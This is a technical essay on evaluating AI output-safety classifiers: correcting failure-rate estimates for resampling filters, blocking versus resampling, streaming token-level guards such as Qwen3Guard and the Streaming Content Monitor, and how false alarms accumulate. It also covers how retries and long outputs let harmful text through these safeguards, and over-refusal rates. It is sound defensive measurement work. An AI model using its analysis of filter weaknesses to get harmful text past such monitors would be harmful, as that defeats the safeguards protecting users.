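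The weights are also estimates, and they tend to be too high for prompts with low acceptance rates. If the true acceptance probability is 8.4%, the average weight from 100 completions is more than 10% too high, because getting fewer accepted completions than expected raises the weight more than getting the same number above expected lowers it. The study acknowledges a slight bias. One way to avoid it is to count how many draws the system needs to get an accepted completion and average this over several runs, which gives an unbiased estimate of 1/a(x).

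### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose that 90% of prompts are mild and lead to harmful completions 1% of the time, while the other 10% are risky and lead to them 90% of the time. The classifier again misses 1% of harmful texts and rejects 25% of harmless ones, whatever the prompt. On average, a test with one completion for each of 100,000 prompts would give these counts.

| | Mild prompts | Risky prompts | All prompts |
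|---|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful texts | 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Accepted texts | 66,834 | 840 | 67,674 |
| Accepted harmful texts | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Weight of each accepted text | 1.35 | 11.9 | – |
| Weighted harmful texts | 12.1 | 1,071.4 | 1,083.5 |
| Total weight | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 67,674 accepted texts, 99 are harmful, an unweighted rate of about 0.15%. The weighted rate, which is what users of the filtered generator would experience, is about 1.1%. The unweighted rate is too low by a factor of about seven because the risky prompts make up 10% of what users send but only 1.2% of the accepted test texts.

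Ziegler and colleagues warn that the unweighted figure will be too low if prompts that often lead to injury also have a higher miss rate. In the example, the figure is too low even though the miss rate is 1% for both kinds of prompt. A higher miss rate on risky prompts would make the underestimate worse. If the classifier missed 3% of the harmful texts on those prompts, the filtered failure rate would be about 2.7%.

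The example also helps show a problem with the study's own formula. Both sums run over the whole test set, including the texts that the classifier rejected, so the formula would give 45% for the example. That is the prevalence of harm among all the texts that the classifier reads while the filter is running, counting every rejected draw, not a measure of how often harm gets through the filter.

The main text of the version that Ziegler and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, omits the filtered failure rate, and the appendix repeats the formula from the earlier preprint. The study's results can't have come from the formula as printed. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, so even if every injurious snippet had a weight of 1 and every other snippet a weight of 100, the formula would still give about 25 failures in 100,000, while the study reports between 2 and 5. The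 paper also describes the quantity of interest as the fraction of accepted examples that are false negatives, so the team almost certainly summed over accepted texts only and left that restriction out of the formula by mistake. Code based on the formula needs the restriction added.

### What the story filter let through

The four classifiers in the study differed only in their training data. The baseline learned from ordinary labelled snippets. For the others, the team replaced some of these with texts meant to fool the classifier, adding one kind at a time: snippets that people wrote by hand, paraphrases of those by the language model GPT-3, and rewrites that people made with a special editing tool. Each training set had 166,210 snippets, so any difference in results would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

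The table shows how the classifiers did on the 100,033 ordinary test snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The unweighted figures are calculated from the study's counts and false alarm rates.

| Training data | Missed injuries | False alarm rate | Unweighted failures per 100,000 | Filtered failures per 100,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
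| Plus handwritten texts | 3 | 27.0% | 4.2 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 2.8 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 2.7 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The unfiltered generator wrote an injury in about 2.4% of snippets, so the baseline filter reduced the rate roughly 800-fold. This was a very good result for a small classifier in 2022, although the task was narrow. Each classifier had only two or three misses, too few to tell them apart. Ziegler and colleagues also compared them at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1. The higher thresholds produced many more misses, but still no meaningful difference between the classifiers.

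Weighting changed the estimates little. For the baseline, it raised the estimate from about 2.75 to 3.0 in 100,000. Since the total weight roughly equals the number of test snippets, the two missed injuries must have had a combined weight of about 3, or 1.5 each. They came from prompts where the classifier accepted about two thirds of completions, which is close to the average. The classifier trained on tool-assisted rewrites missed injuries on even easier prompts, with weights of about 1.1, so weighting lowered its estimate.

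A single missed injury with a weight of 100 would have added about 100 failures per 100,000 and made the baseline look more than thirty times worse. According to the study, the test may have failed to include such a miss, in which case even its wide intervals are too narrow.

Before labelling anything, a developer can check whether weighting might matter by comparing how often the classifier rejects random completions with how often it rejects completions proposed while the filter is running. The two rates would be the same if every prompt had the same acceptance probability. In the example, they are 32% and 58%. The story filter's classifiers similarly rejected proposals about twice as often as random snippets, so its acceptance probabilities varied widely between prompts. Weighting had a small effect there because of where a handful of misses happened to fall, so another team with a similar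 gap shouldn't expect the unweighted figure to be close to the weighted one.

Four snippets account for all nine misses in the table, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In that one, a character reflects that she won't die forgotten, and the completion adds "Not like Alex", which implies that Alex is dead. All four classifiers missed a line about someone's "past life", which technically implies a death. In another snippet, someone "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting and might have been drunk. In the last, a wounded character may need company for a couple of nights. The classifier trained on tool-assisted rewrites missed no clearly injurious snippets.

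At failure rates this low, the result depends heavily on how broadly harm is defined. Ziegler told Filan that the team's definition had been too broad for testing. He would have preferred to test with a narrow definition covering the failures that really matter, and to train with a broader one to give the classifier a margin of safety. Under a narrow definition, most of the nine misses would probably no longer count as failures, but the remaining failures would be even rarer and harder to measure.

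### Setting the threshold by quality

A filter can reach almost any failure rate if its developer doesn't care how much harmless text it rejects. The story filter's threshold therefore depended on how people rated the quality of the filtered completions.

Ziegler and colleagues built one set of quality judgements that they could reuse for every classifier and threshold. For each prompt, they drew 4 to 100 pairs of completions from the unfiltered generator and asked people which of the two was better. A tie counted as half a win for each. To simulate a filter with a given threshold, they kept only the completions that the classifier scored below it and calculated their win rate. A win rate of 50% meant that filtering had not affected quality.

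Prompts with high rejection rates got more pairs, because a small sample might not have included any completion that a strict filter would accept. The team chose the number of pairs to give a 90% chance of at least one such completion, with a minimum of 4 pairs and a maximum of 100. Prompts that still had none counted as losses for the filter, because leaving them out would have made strict thresholds look better than they were.

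The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%, which gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. As a check, it ran each filter on 5,000 new prompts and had people compare the results with unfiltered completions. The filtered completions won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time. There was probably a small real loss in quality, since all four scores were below 50% and the confidence interval for the classifier trained on paraphrases ended just below 50%. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as no significant loss, which is fair as a practical judgement.

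The filter also required extra computation. The classifiers rejected between 26% and 30% of random snippets, counting both false alarms and correct rejections. In use, they rejected 50–60% of proposals, so the system needed about two to two and a half draws per output. If a product needs to use less computation, Ziegler and colleagues suggest training the generator to write completions that the classifier accepts. But this would create a new generator that had been rewarded for any harmful text the classifier missed, so the old failure rate would no longer apply.

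During development, the team used a substitute for quality that needed no human raters: the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a filter that resamples, the divergence from the unfiltered generator is the average of −ln a(x) over the prompts, where a(x) is the acceptance probability for prompt x. The team trained 25 versions of each classifier, set each one's threshold to give a divergence of 0.5, and kept the version with the lowest miss rate. A divergence of 0.5 corresponds to a geometric mean acceptance probability of about 61%. The measure is convenient for comparing versions, but it can't replace the human comparisons because it counts the rejection of a brilliant sentence and a terrible one as the same loss.

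An average quality score can also hide serious damage on a few prompts. The baseline's 49.3% could mean that filtering made every completion very slightly worse, or that filtered completions always lost on 1.4% of prompts and were as good as unfiltered ones on the rest. Either would be acceptable in a story generator. In a medical assistant, those 1.4% might be the questions about overdoses, so a developer should check quality by subject before accepting the average.

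### Tasks with few good answers

The threshold could be strict without much loss of quality partly because a story can continue in many ways. If the classifier rejects a sword fight, the generator can write a conversation instead, and readers may like it just as much. Filan contrasted this with Go, in which it is hard to win without playing very precisely. Ziegler agreed that the task had made it easier to maintain quality, and guessed that a filter for a more demanding task couldn't be as strict without a significant loss of performance. The published study attributes much of the filter's reliability to the strict thresholds and leaves other tasks to future work.

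Ziegler's guess is reasonable, but a shortage of good answers is not enough to cause the problem. False alarms lower quality when the classifier rejects good answers more often than poor ones. If half of the harmless answers are good, and the classifier rejects 60% of the good ones but only 10% of the poor ones, good answers make up 31% of the harmless answers it accepts. If it rejects both equally often, the good share stays the same, even when that share is only 5%, and the only effect of false alarms is that more draws are needed.

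This is likely to happen in many practical tasks. A useful answer about storing pesticides safely has to specify which chemicals react with each other, and a cautious classifier may reject it for those details. A vague answer, such as advice to read the label, would pass. Resampling then favours vague answers, and the more times the system resamples, the more likely it is to end with one.

Tasks with a single right answer are the extreme case, because correct answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. A classifier that rejects one may reject them all, and the system will then keep drawing until it finds a wrong answer that passes. Before using a very low threshold, a developer should measure the false alarm rate separately for good and poor answers. For programming or mathematics, automatic checks can often sort the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to compare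 them. For advice or explanations, Redwood's paired comparisons are still a sensible method, but the raters need to know enough to notice when a fluent answer leaves out the important part.

### Filters that block instead of resampling

Many products show a refusal instead of drawing again. Each prompt then has only one draw, so every accepted text should have a weight of 1 and the unweighted calculation is correct. In the example with mild and risky prompts, a blocking filter would show harmful text in response to 99 of 100,000 prompts, compared with 1,083 for a resampling filter with the same classifier and threshold.

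The blocking filter lets harm through on about 0.10% of prompts, or 0.15% of the answers users see, because it refuses to answer nearly a third of the prompts. Both rates are valid, but a comparison between two filters should use the same one for both. The rate per prompt is usually better for estimating total harm, because a developer can multiply it by the number of prompts users send, and blocking more harmless answers doesn't change it.

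A system can also resample a limited number of times and then refuse. If it makes at most n draws, the correct weight for an accepted text is

[1 − (1 − a(x))^n] / a(x).

This equals 1 when n is 1, and approaches 1/a(x) as n grows. It is also the average number of draws the system makes for the prompt, including the times it gives up, so a team can estimate it by running the system repeatedly and counting the draws. To get the rate per prompt, the team has to divide the weighted number of harmful texts by the number of prompts in the test, since some prompts now produce no answer. The table shows the effect of the limit in the same example.

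| Maximum draws | Prompts that get an answer | Harmful outputs per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 99 |
| 3 | 90.8% | 260 |
| 10 | 95.8% | 638 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 1,083 |

Allowing three draws instead of one lets the system answer almost all the mild prompts. Beyond three, nearly all the additional answers are to risky prompts, and more than one in ten of those answers is harmful. The story filter allowed 100 draws before it returned nothing, which suited a study whose quality measure counted a missing completion as a loss. A product that can tolerate occasional refusals would probably do better with a much lower limit, because a prompt whose completions have been rejected several times in a row is probably risky, and another draw is unlikely to produce a harmless answer.

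The choice of threshold also depends on whether the system blocks flagged text or resamples it. With blocking, the user sees every false alarm as a refusal, so developers usually start from the share of harmless traffic they are willing to refuse, as Anthropic did when it set its thresholds on WildChat. With resampling, the threshold can be much lower, but if the extra false alarms lead to many more draws on risky prompts, safety improves less than the miss rate does.

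Users can turn a blocking filter into a resampling one by asking again. If users who get a refusal press "try again" up to nine times, the system behaves like one with a limit of ten draws, and the expected number of harmful outputs in the example rises from 99 to 638 per 100,000 prompts. Developers who report a failure rate for a blocking filter should therefore check their logs to see how often users retry after a refusal, and calculate the weights from the number of draws users make.

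## Judging a sentence, an unfinished output or the whole output

The story filter judged one new sentence at a time. A chatbot's answer can be several paragraphs long, and most chatbots display it word by word as the generator writes it. The developer can have the classifier judge each sentence, the unfinished output at regular intervals, or only the whole output. The miss rate for one of these units does not reliably predict the miss rate for the others, because the classifier reads different text and has a different number of chances to make a mistake.

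### What the classifier can miss

A classifier that reads single sentences can miss harm spread over several harmless ones. In a recipe for a poison, one sentence may name a solvent, another a temperature and another a drying time, and each could come from a school chemistry lesson. The classifier may also reject a sentence that is harmless in context, such as a slur that a history essay quotes to condemn it. Adding the earlier text solves part of this problem, and Redwood's classifier read the three sentences of the prompt. But earlier text doesn't help when the next sentence retracts the one being judged.

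A classifier that reads the whole output has all the context, but the harm may be a small part of a long text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a response in its FineHarm dataset that sorts four numbers, offers a poem about the ocean, lists steps for breaking into someone's email account and ends with an omelette recipe. If a classifier's score depends on the text as a whole, enough harmless text could bring the score below the threshold. A team can test for this by inserting the same harmful passage into harmless texts of increasing length and checking whether the miss rate rises. The verdict also comes only after the generator has finished, which is too late if the user has been reading the output as it appears.

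With an unfinished output, the classifier has only the text up to the current word. Whether the missing part matters depends on the kind of harm. The email instructions in the FineHarm example end with a note that the steps are unethical, but the note doesn't make them any less usable. A false medical claim, however, may be corrected in the next sentence. Labelling instructions should therefore specify, for each category of harm, whether a retraction cancels it. Where it doesn't, an output that becomes harmful stays harmful, and labellers can mark where the harm began.

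### Labels for unfinished text

Some unfinished outputs have no settled label, because their harm depends on what the generator writes next. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". The text contains no instructions yet, but they probably follow. If a classifier stops the output here, whether that counts as a mistake depends on how the researchers assign labels.

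The easiest method is to copy the label of the whole output to every unfinished version of it, so a harmful answer is labelled harmful from its first word, even if that word is harmless, such as "The". *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts from copied labels and refines them during training. Its classifier is a small addition to the chatbot and, like Anthropic's probes, uses the chatbot's internal numbers. It keeps a typical profile of harmful tokens and another of harmless tokens, and gradually shifts each token's label towards the profile that the token resembles more.

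This saves the work of labelling tokens by hand, but the team checked the result on only 30 prompts and responses, with 2,694 tokens. ShieldHead's F1 on these tokens was 84.7%. People had marked 65% of the tokens as unsafe, so a classifier that called every token unsafe would have scored about 79%.

Another method is to find the point where the output first becomes harmful and label everything before it as harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automated this to train the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The team cut off a harmful response after each token and had several language models continue it. The whole-output version of Qwen3Guard then classified the completed texts. If it classified at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial (a middle category for text whose harm depends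 on the context or the policy), a larger model classified the cut-off text alone, with instructions not to guess what came next. The team took the first token at which both tests indicated harm as the starting point, and gave that token and every later one the response's label.

The team added the larger model because a generator may tend to produce harmful continuations whatever the latest token is. The bomb sentence could easily lead to harmful continuations 85% of the time, but a judge given only that sentence should label it harmless.

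*Predict, Don't React* takes the opposite view and uses the forecast itself as the label. If s is the unfinished text and z is the rest of the output, the label is

v(x, s) = Σ π(z|x, s)c(x, sz),

which is the probability that the finished output will be harmful. (The paper uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 in place of c.) Under this definition, the bomb sentence gets a high value if the likely continuations are harmful.

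The formula contains π, so the label depends on the generator. Suppose an uncensored model would complete the bomb sentence with real instructions 90% of the time, and a well-trained chatbot only 5% of the time. The same words would then have a label of 0.9 with the first generator and 0.05 with the second. A developer who replaces the generator would need new continuations and new labels, even for old texts. Labels for harm that has already appeared carry over better to a new generator, although Qwen3Guard's also depend partly on the models that wrote the continuations.

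### How false alarms add up

Repeated checks give a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on a harmless output has a false alarm rate of f, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless answer checked 50 times has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The Qwen team simulated a product that reran the whole-output classifier every 32 tokens, which means 50 checks on a 1,600-token answer. Keeping the false alarm rate for the whole answer at 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per check.

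Real checks are correlated, because each one covers almost the same text as the one before, with the same prompt, subject and style. If the word "overdose" in a leaflet on drug safety triggers the classifier once, it will probably trigger it again at the next check, whereas an answer about growing tomatoes may never trigger it. Suppose 98% of harmless outputs never cause a false alarm, and the other 2% cause one at half of their checks. The average false alarm rate per check is still 1%, but the classifier stops only about 2% of harmless outputs.

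Independence is not the worst case either. If every false alarm fell on a different output, 50 checks at 1% each would stop half of all harmless outputs. A rate of 1% per check is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 50% per output. The only reliable way to find out is to run the whole stopping procedure on complete harmless outputs and count how many it stops at any point. (Missed harm can also accumulate over a long output.)

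Streaming classifiers usually wait for more than one suspicious token before stopping an output. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scores every token and stops the output once k tokens have reached the threshold, wherever they are in the text. The main tests used a k of 4. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

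This running count never resets, so a harmless output is more likely to be flagged the longer it is. If 0.5% of harmless tokens independently reached the threshold, the chance of collecting four would be about 2% in 200 tokens and about 74% in 1,000. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead requires two suspicious tokens in a row. At the same error rate, its chance of a false alarm in 1,000 tokens would be about 2.5%. That estimate assumes that errors on neighbouring tokens are independent, which is less likely than for tokens further apart. Both rules need testing on harmless outputs of the length the product will generate.

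### The cost of judging partial text

Li and colleagues measured how well classifiers trained on whole outputs judge partial ones. For this they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with responses. They took many of the responses from the WildGuard dataset and generated additional harmful ones with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. They labeled the new responses by a vote among Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard.

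A language model then split each response into sentences and labelled each one. The team kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none. They then labelled single words by part of speech. In a harmful sentence, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives counted as harmful, and function words such as prepositions did not. This rule marked about a third of the words in harmful responses as harmful.

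They set aside a tenth of the data for testing and trained four ordinary classifiers on complete responses. Each classifier then judged the test responses as a whole, and again after every token using the k-token rule. The table gives the error rates, calculated from the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the classifiers labelled correctly. Macro F1 is F1 averaged over the two classes, as in the HateBench results.

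| Classifier | Text judged | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Whole | 3.1% | 4.1% | 96.4 |
| ModernBERT | Partial | 9.3% | 3.5% | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Whole | 3.2% | 5.5% | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Partial | 12.4% | 9.4% | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Whole | 1.9% | 1.7% | 98.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Partial | 20.8% | 1.3% | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole | 6.7% | 7.7% | 92.8 |
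| Qwen2.5-7B | Partial | 36.8% | 1.6% | 78.6 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Partial | 2.3% | 2.8% | 97.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93.3% of harmless responses when it judged them whole, but only 63.2% when it judged them token by token. The monitor, which starts from the same language model but is trained on word labels as well as response labels, accepted 97.7%.

Most of the decline in performance comes from false alarms, and the miss rate fell for three of the four ordinary classifiers. Checking each response repeatedly would be enough to produce this pattern. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between training on complete text and judging incomplete text. That probably contributes too, but their comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Judging each response only once, say after 50 tokens, would show the effect of the mismatch without the effect of repeated checks.

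The 7B result also makes the monitor's advantage look larger than it probably is. The monitor's lead was 18.9 points at this size, compared with 10.1 for the 1.5B models and 6.9 for the 0.5B models. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the smaller models even on whole responses, so its training may have gone badly. Its best settings on partial text, a threshold of 0.9 and a k of 10, were also the highest the team tried, so a stricter rule might have prevented more false alarms.

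### Early detection and the prompt

The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed 18% of the tokens. This is surprisingly early, given that the harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the responses.

One possible explanation is that the monitor also reads the prompt. About 99% of the harmful responses in FineHarm (12,677 of 12,837) followed harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would therefore do fairly well. The table compares this rule's scores, calculated from the counts for the whole dataset, with the results on the test set.

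| | Prompt-only rule | Qwen2.5-7B on partial text | Streaming Content Monitor, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses accepted | 62.5% | 63.2% | 97.7% |
| Harmful responses caught | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Precision | 67.5% | 67.9% | 97.1% |
| Macro F1 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so Qwen2.5-7B may have stopped nearly every response to a harmful prompt and few others. Similar totals can't prove this, and Li and colleagues don't specify whether Qwen2.5-7B received the prompts.

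The monitor clearly does more than the prompt-only rule. Even if all its false alarms fell on harmless responses to harmful prompts, it would still have accepted about 94% of those responses. But it may have done this without detecting much harm. Many of those harmless responses are probably refusals, which are usually recognisable from the first few words. A monitor could learn to stop whenever the prompt is harmful and the response doesn't open with a refusal, which would explain both the accuracy and the early stops.

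The shortcut would fail on harmful answers to innocent prompts, but FineHarm has only 160 of these, with about 16 of them in the test set. To check for it, the team could run the monitor without the prompts, swap harmful prompts for harmless ones, or cut each response off just before its first harmful sentence and count how often the monitor has already stopped it. The sentence labels needed for the last check already exist.

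The way FineHarm was built also removed many of the hardest harmless texts. The labelling model was instructed to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", and a harmless response with even one marked sentence was discarded. This step appears to account for most or all of the fall from 29,564 harmless responses to 16,245. A history essay that quotes a slur, or a leaflet that explains the signs of an overdose, could easily have been among the 13,319 removed. The monitor's false alarm rate of 2.3% therefore applies to responses in which a cautious language model found nothing sensitive.

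The training and test texts also share their sources and labelling methods, so a monitor that copies the quirks of those methods will score well. Li and colleagues observe that their monitor stops mainly at nouns and verbs, but this was almost inevitable because it was trained with the part-of-speech rule, under which function words are never harmful. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for their view that the monitor attends to harmful actions and their objects.

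The 7B monitor scored lower on other data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran it on responses from three public benchmarks. Its F1 for the harmful class averaged 74.5 (59.8 on SafeRLHF, 83.4 on BeaverTails and 80.4 on Aegis2.0), compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, because the best whole-output guard in the same test averaged only 78.0, but the monitor did only about as well there as other streaming guards.

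### Two versions of the same guard

Qwen3Guard allows a better comparison of streaming and whole-output judgement, because both versions come from the same base models and follow the same safety policy. The table shows the average F1 on seven sets of English responses.

| Size | Whole-output version | Streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 |

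A loss of two or three points is small compared with the losses of Li and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, which suggests that training on partial text removes much of the problem. All six averages are somewhat inflated, because the Qwen team counted controversial verdicts as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score on each set. The 8B model lost less than a point on BeaverTails but 4.8 points on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. Missing context may matter most for texts that look harmful but aren't.

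F1 can also hide a shift from misses to false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 0.6B whole-output and streaming versions on answers from GPT-4o, with GPT-5 as the judge. The average over-refusal rate on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects rose from 17.1% with the whole-output version to 28.4% with the streaming version, while the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 30.3% to 17.2%. The streaming version was stricter on both kinds of prompt, as classifiers with many chances to raise an alarm tend to be.

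### When the alarm comes

A streaming classifier can have a high F1 score and still stop harmful responses too late to be useful, because F1 counts a stop at the last word as a success. Its timing needs a separate test, in which people mark where the harm begins.

The Qwen team first considered having annotators mark single tokens, but agreement was low, so the annotators marked the earliest harmful sentence instead. In 813 responses, the first token that the streaming classifier flagged fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. Another 569 samples included the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which is often long and disorganised. In these, the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The team had discarded texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the results apply to cases where the harm has a fairly clear starting point.

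Fang and colleagues got a different result with 300 responses, which they chose because the harm was easy to locate. People marked the first token with explicitly harmful content. Both the Streaming Content Monitor and the 8B streaming Qwen3Guard tended to stop before the marked token. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen team's figure, since the texts were different and a stop several tokens early can still fall in the right sentence.

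Fang and colleagues interpret these early stops as premature reactions to keywords. That is plausible, and so is the prompt shortcut in the monitor's case. But a classifier that forecasts harm should also stop early when a response is going to become harmful. We can't tell good forecasts from premature guesses using harmful responses alone, so the test also needs harmless responses that look dangerous halfway through.

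Fang and colleagues' own system, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a model that converts the numbers a whole-output guard computes internally for each token into a long list of features, most of them zero. The team picked the features (typically 32) that differed most consistently between safe and unsafe texts. A weighted sum of these features gives each token a score, and the system stops the output when the score passes a threshold. NExT-Guard's stopping points matched the human marks more closely than the other two classifiers' did.

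Its lead in accuracy is less certain. NExT-Guard's average F1 on responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the next best streaming guard, the 4B Qwen3Guard. Almost all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard 63.7. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind, and on Aegis2.0 the two were practically equal. Results on SafeRLHF also vary widely between studies. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 44.1 in Fang and colleagues' test and 87.4 in Xuan and colleagues', probably because they used different versions or selections of the data.

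### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Wang and colleagues' system, FreoStream, checks a streaming guard's flags before blocking the output. In their example, a streaming guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" at the last word even when the text is about preventing overdoses. When FreoStream's guard flags a token, a second component predicts a summary of what the generator will write next, reasons about the text so far and this prediction, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the output only if both verdicts are unsafe.

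On the harmless but sensitive prompts, FreoStream reduced the average over-refusal rate from 28.4% to 7.2% for GPT-4o's answers and from 19.4% to 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1's. The team had also retrained the streaming guard to resist jailbreaks, so the most informative comparison is with the retrained guard alone. Adding the second component to that guard cut over-refusal on GPT-4o's answers from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. At least on these benchmarks, nearly all the alarms the second component cancelled were false.

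The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 8B streaming Qwen3Guard, one of the baselines, has an average over-refusal rate of about 11% in the main comparisons and 16.7% in a later one. The prompts are also much more sensitive than ordinary traffic, so a product would have fewer false alarms to remove. Because the second component runs while the generator keeps writing, harmful text can reach the user before that component has classified it, unless the product holds the text back.

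### Choosing a unit and a metric

The right unit depends mainly on what the product does with the verdict.

| Use | Unit | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking before display | The whole output, or each new passage with all the text before it | Miss rate and false alarm rate per output, and waiting time |
| Stopping midway | The unfinished output, under the complete stopping rule | Share of harmless outputs stopped at any point, and harmful text displayed before the stop |
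| Review afterwards | The whole output, with scores for passages if it is long | Precision at the real prevalence, and miss rate |

If the product can wait until the generator has finished, a whole-output classifier is usually the best choice. The ordinary error rates apply, or the filtered failure rate if the product generates another output after a rejection. Many products can't make users wait for the whole output, but they can hold back each paragraph until the classifier has checked it along with everything before it. False alarms then accumulate again over the repeated checks, and the checks can take a lot of compute if the classifier has to start from the beginning each time. Such a classifier would process 40,800 tokens to check a 1,600-token answer every 32 tokens, about 25 times the length of the answer.

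If a classifier can stop an output midway, the test should measure how much harmful text the user has read by the time it stops. Suppose a classifier stops 97% of harmful outputs, but a quarter of those stops come after all the harmful text has appeared. Users would then see all the harmful text in about 27% of harmful outputs, not just the 3% that the classifier missed. How much text a user must read before it does harm depends on the type of harm, since one word can be an insult, while half a set of instructions may be useless.

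When the classifier stops outputs before any harm has appeared, the team needs a different check. They can have the generator finish each of these outputs several times and have people label the continuations. If only 20% of the continuations are harmful, four in five of the early stops were unnecessary for that generator.

When outputs are reviewed after the fact, an early verdict has no value, and precision matters most because people have to read whatever the classifier flags. For long outputs, the developer can reduce dilution by scoring overlapping passages and taking the highest score. The highest-scoring passage also shows reviewers where to look. But longer outputs have more passages, and each is another chance of a false alarm, so the developer should set the threshold using complete outputs of realistic length rather than single passages.

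A product can also combine units, for example by letting a fast streaming classifier pause the display while a slower one judges the text so far. The slower classifier receives only text the first one flags. Both harmful content and harmless content that looks harmful are far more common in this text than in ordinary outputs, so testers have to measure the slower classifier's error rates on a sample of flagged text.

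## Testing over long outputs written one sentence at a time

Someone who uses a story generator usually wants more than one sentence, but the story filter's tests covered a single new sentence after three written by a person. In a 2022 interview with Ziegler, Filan proposed testing rollouts instead, where the three-sentence window moves forward after each accepted sentence and someone checks at the end whether an injury occurred at any point. Ziegler found the idea plausible and said the team had designed the task so that people could use the generator this way. But Ziegler and colleagues never ran the test, and in their study they mention longer stories only as something they had not attempted.

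Rollouts fall between ordinary and adversarial inputs because nobody is trying to fool the classifier, but the prompts are no longer a random sample of fan fiction. From the fourth step on, the window contains only text the generator wrote, which is the case for 97 of the sentences in a 100-sentence story.

Some of the change comes from truncation. Ziegler and colleagues cut each completion off after 32 tokens and added a full stop if the sentence hadn't ended. In their one-step test, labellers judged such a fragment and nothing followed it, but in a rollout it becomes part of the next three prompts, so the generator has to continue from a broken sentence.

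### The chance of harm anywhere in a story

Let h_t be the probability that the sentence at step t is harmful, given that no earlier one was. A story of T sentences stays harmless only if it gets past every step, so the probability of any harm is

1 − ∏(1 − h_t),

where the product runs from t = 1 to T.

A one-step test estimates only h_1. To see why, let F(x) be the probability that the filtered generator writes something harmful after window x, and let p_t(x) be the probability of meeting that window at step t in a story that has been harmless so far. Then

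h_t = Σ p_t(x)F(x).

F stays the same throughout the story because the generator and the classifier take only the window as input, not the length of the story so far. But the distribution of windows changes. At step 1 it is the distribution of ordinary prompts, p(x), and after that it depends on what the filtered generator has written.

If the baseline classifier failed at its estimated rate of 3.0 in 100,000 at every step, about 0.3% of 100-sentence stories would contain an injury. But nothing in the test data supports assuming that the rate is constant. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for chatbots trained on single prompts. Two models can do equally well on the training prompts even though one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a long conversation and the other never does. Ruling this out requires assumptions about how the later contexts resemble the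 ones in the training data.

### Two directions of drift

Suppose the filtered generator fails 1 time in 100,000 in calm contexts and 5 times in 10,000 in violent ones, where it proposes more injuries and needs more draws. The total over 100 sentences then depends on how many of them are written in violent contexts.

| Share of violent contexts | Average failures per 100,000 sentences | Chance of harm in 100 sentences |
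|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.8 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 25.5 | 2.5% |

If 20% of ordinary prompts are violent, a one-step test measures 10.8 failures in 100,000 and forecasts a total failure rate of 1.1%. The true total would be 0.3% if the share of violent contexts fell to 5% as the stories went on, and 2.5% if it rose to 50%. Even at 20%, violent contexts cause more than 90% of the failures, so a small error in estimating their share has a large effect on the forecast.

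Filan suggested that a generator given only peaceful sentences might keep writing peaceful ones, and Ziegler expected the same. The filter removes injuries, a violent opening leaves the window after three steps, and the generator tends to continue in the style of its prompt. Ziegler thought the stories would probably become "kind of boring at some point".

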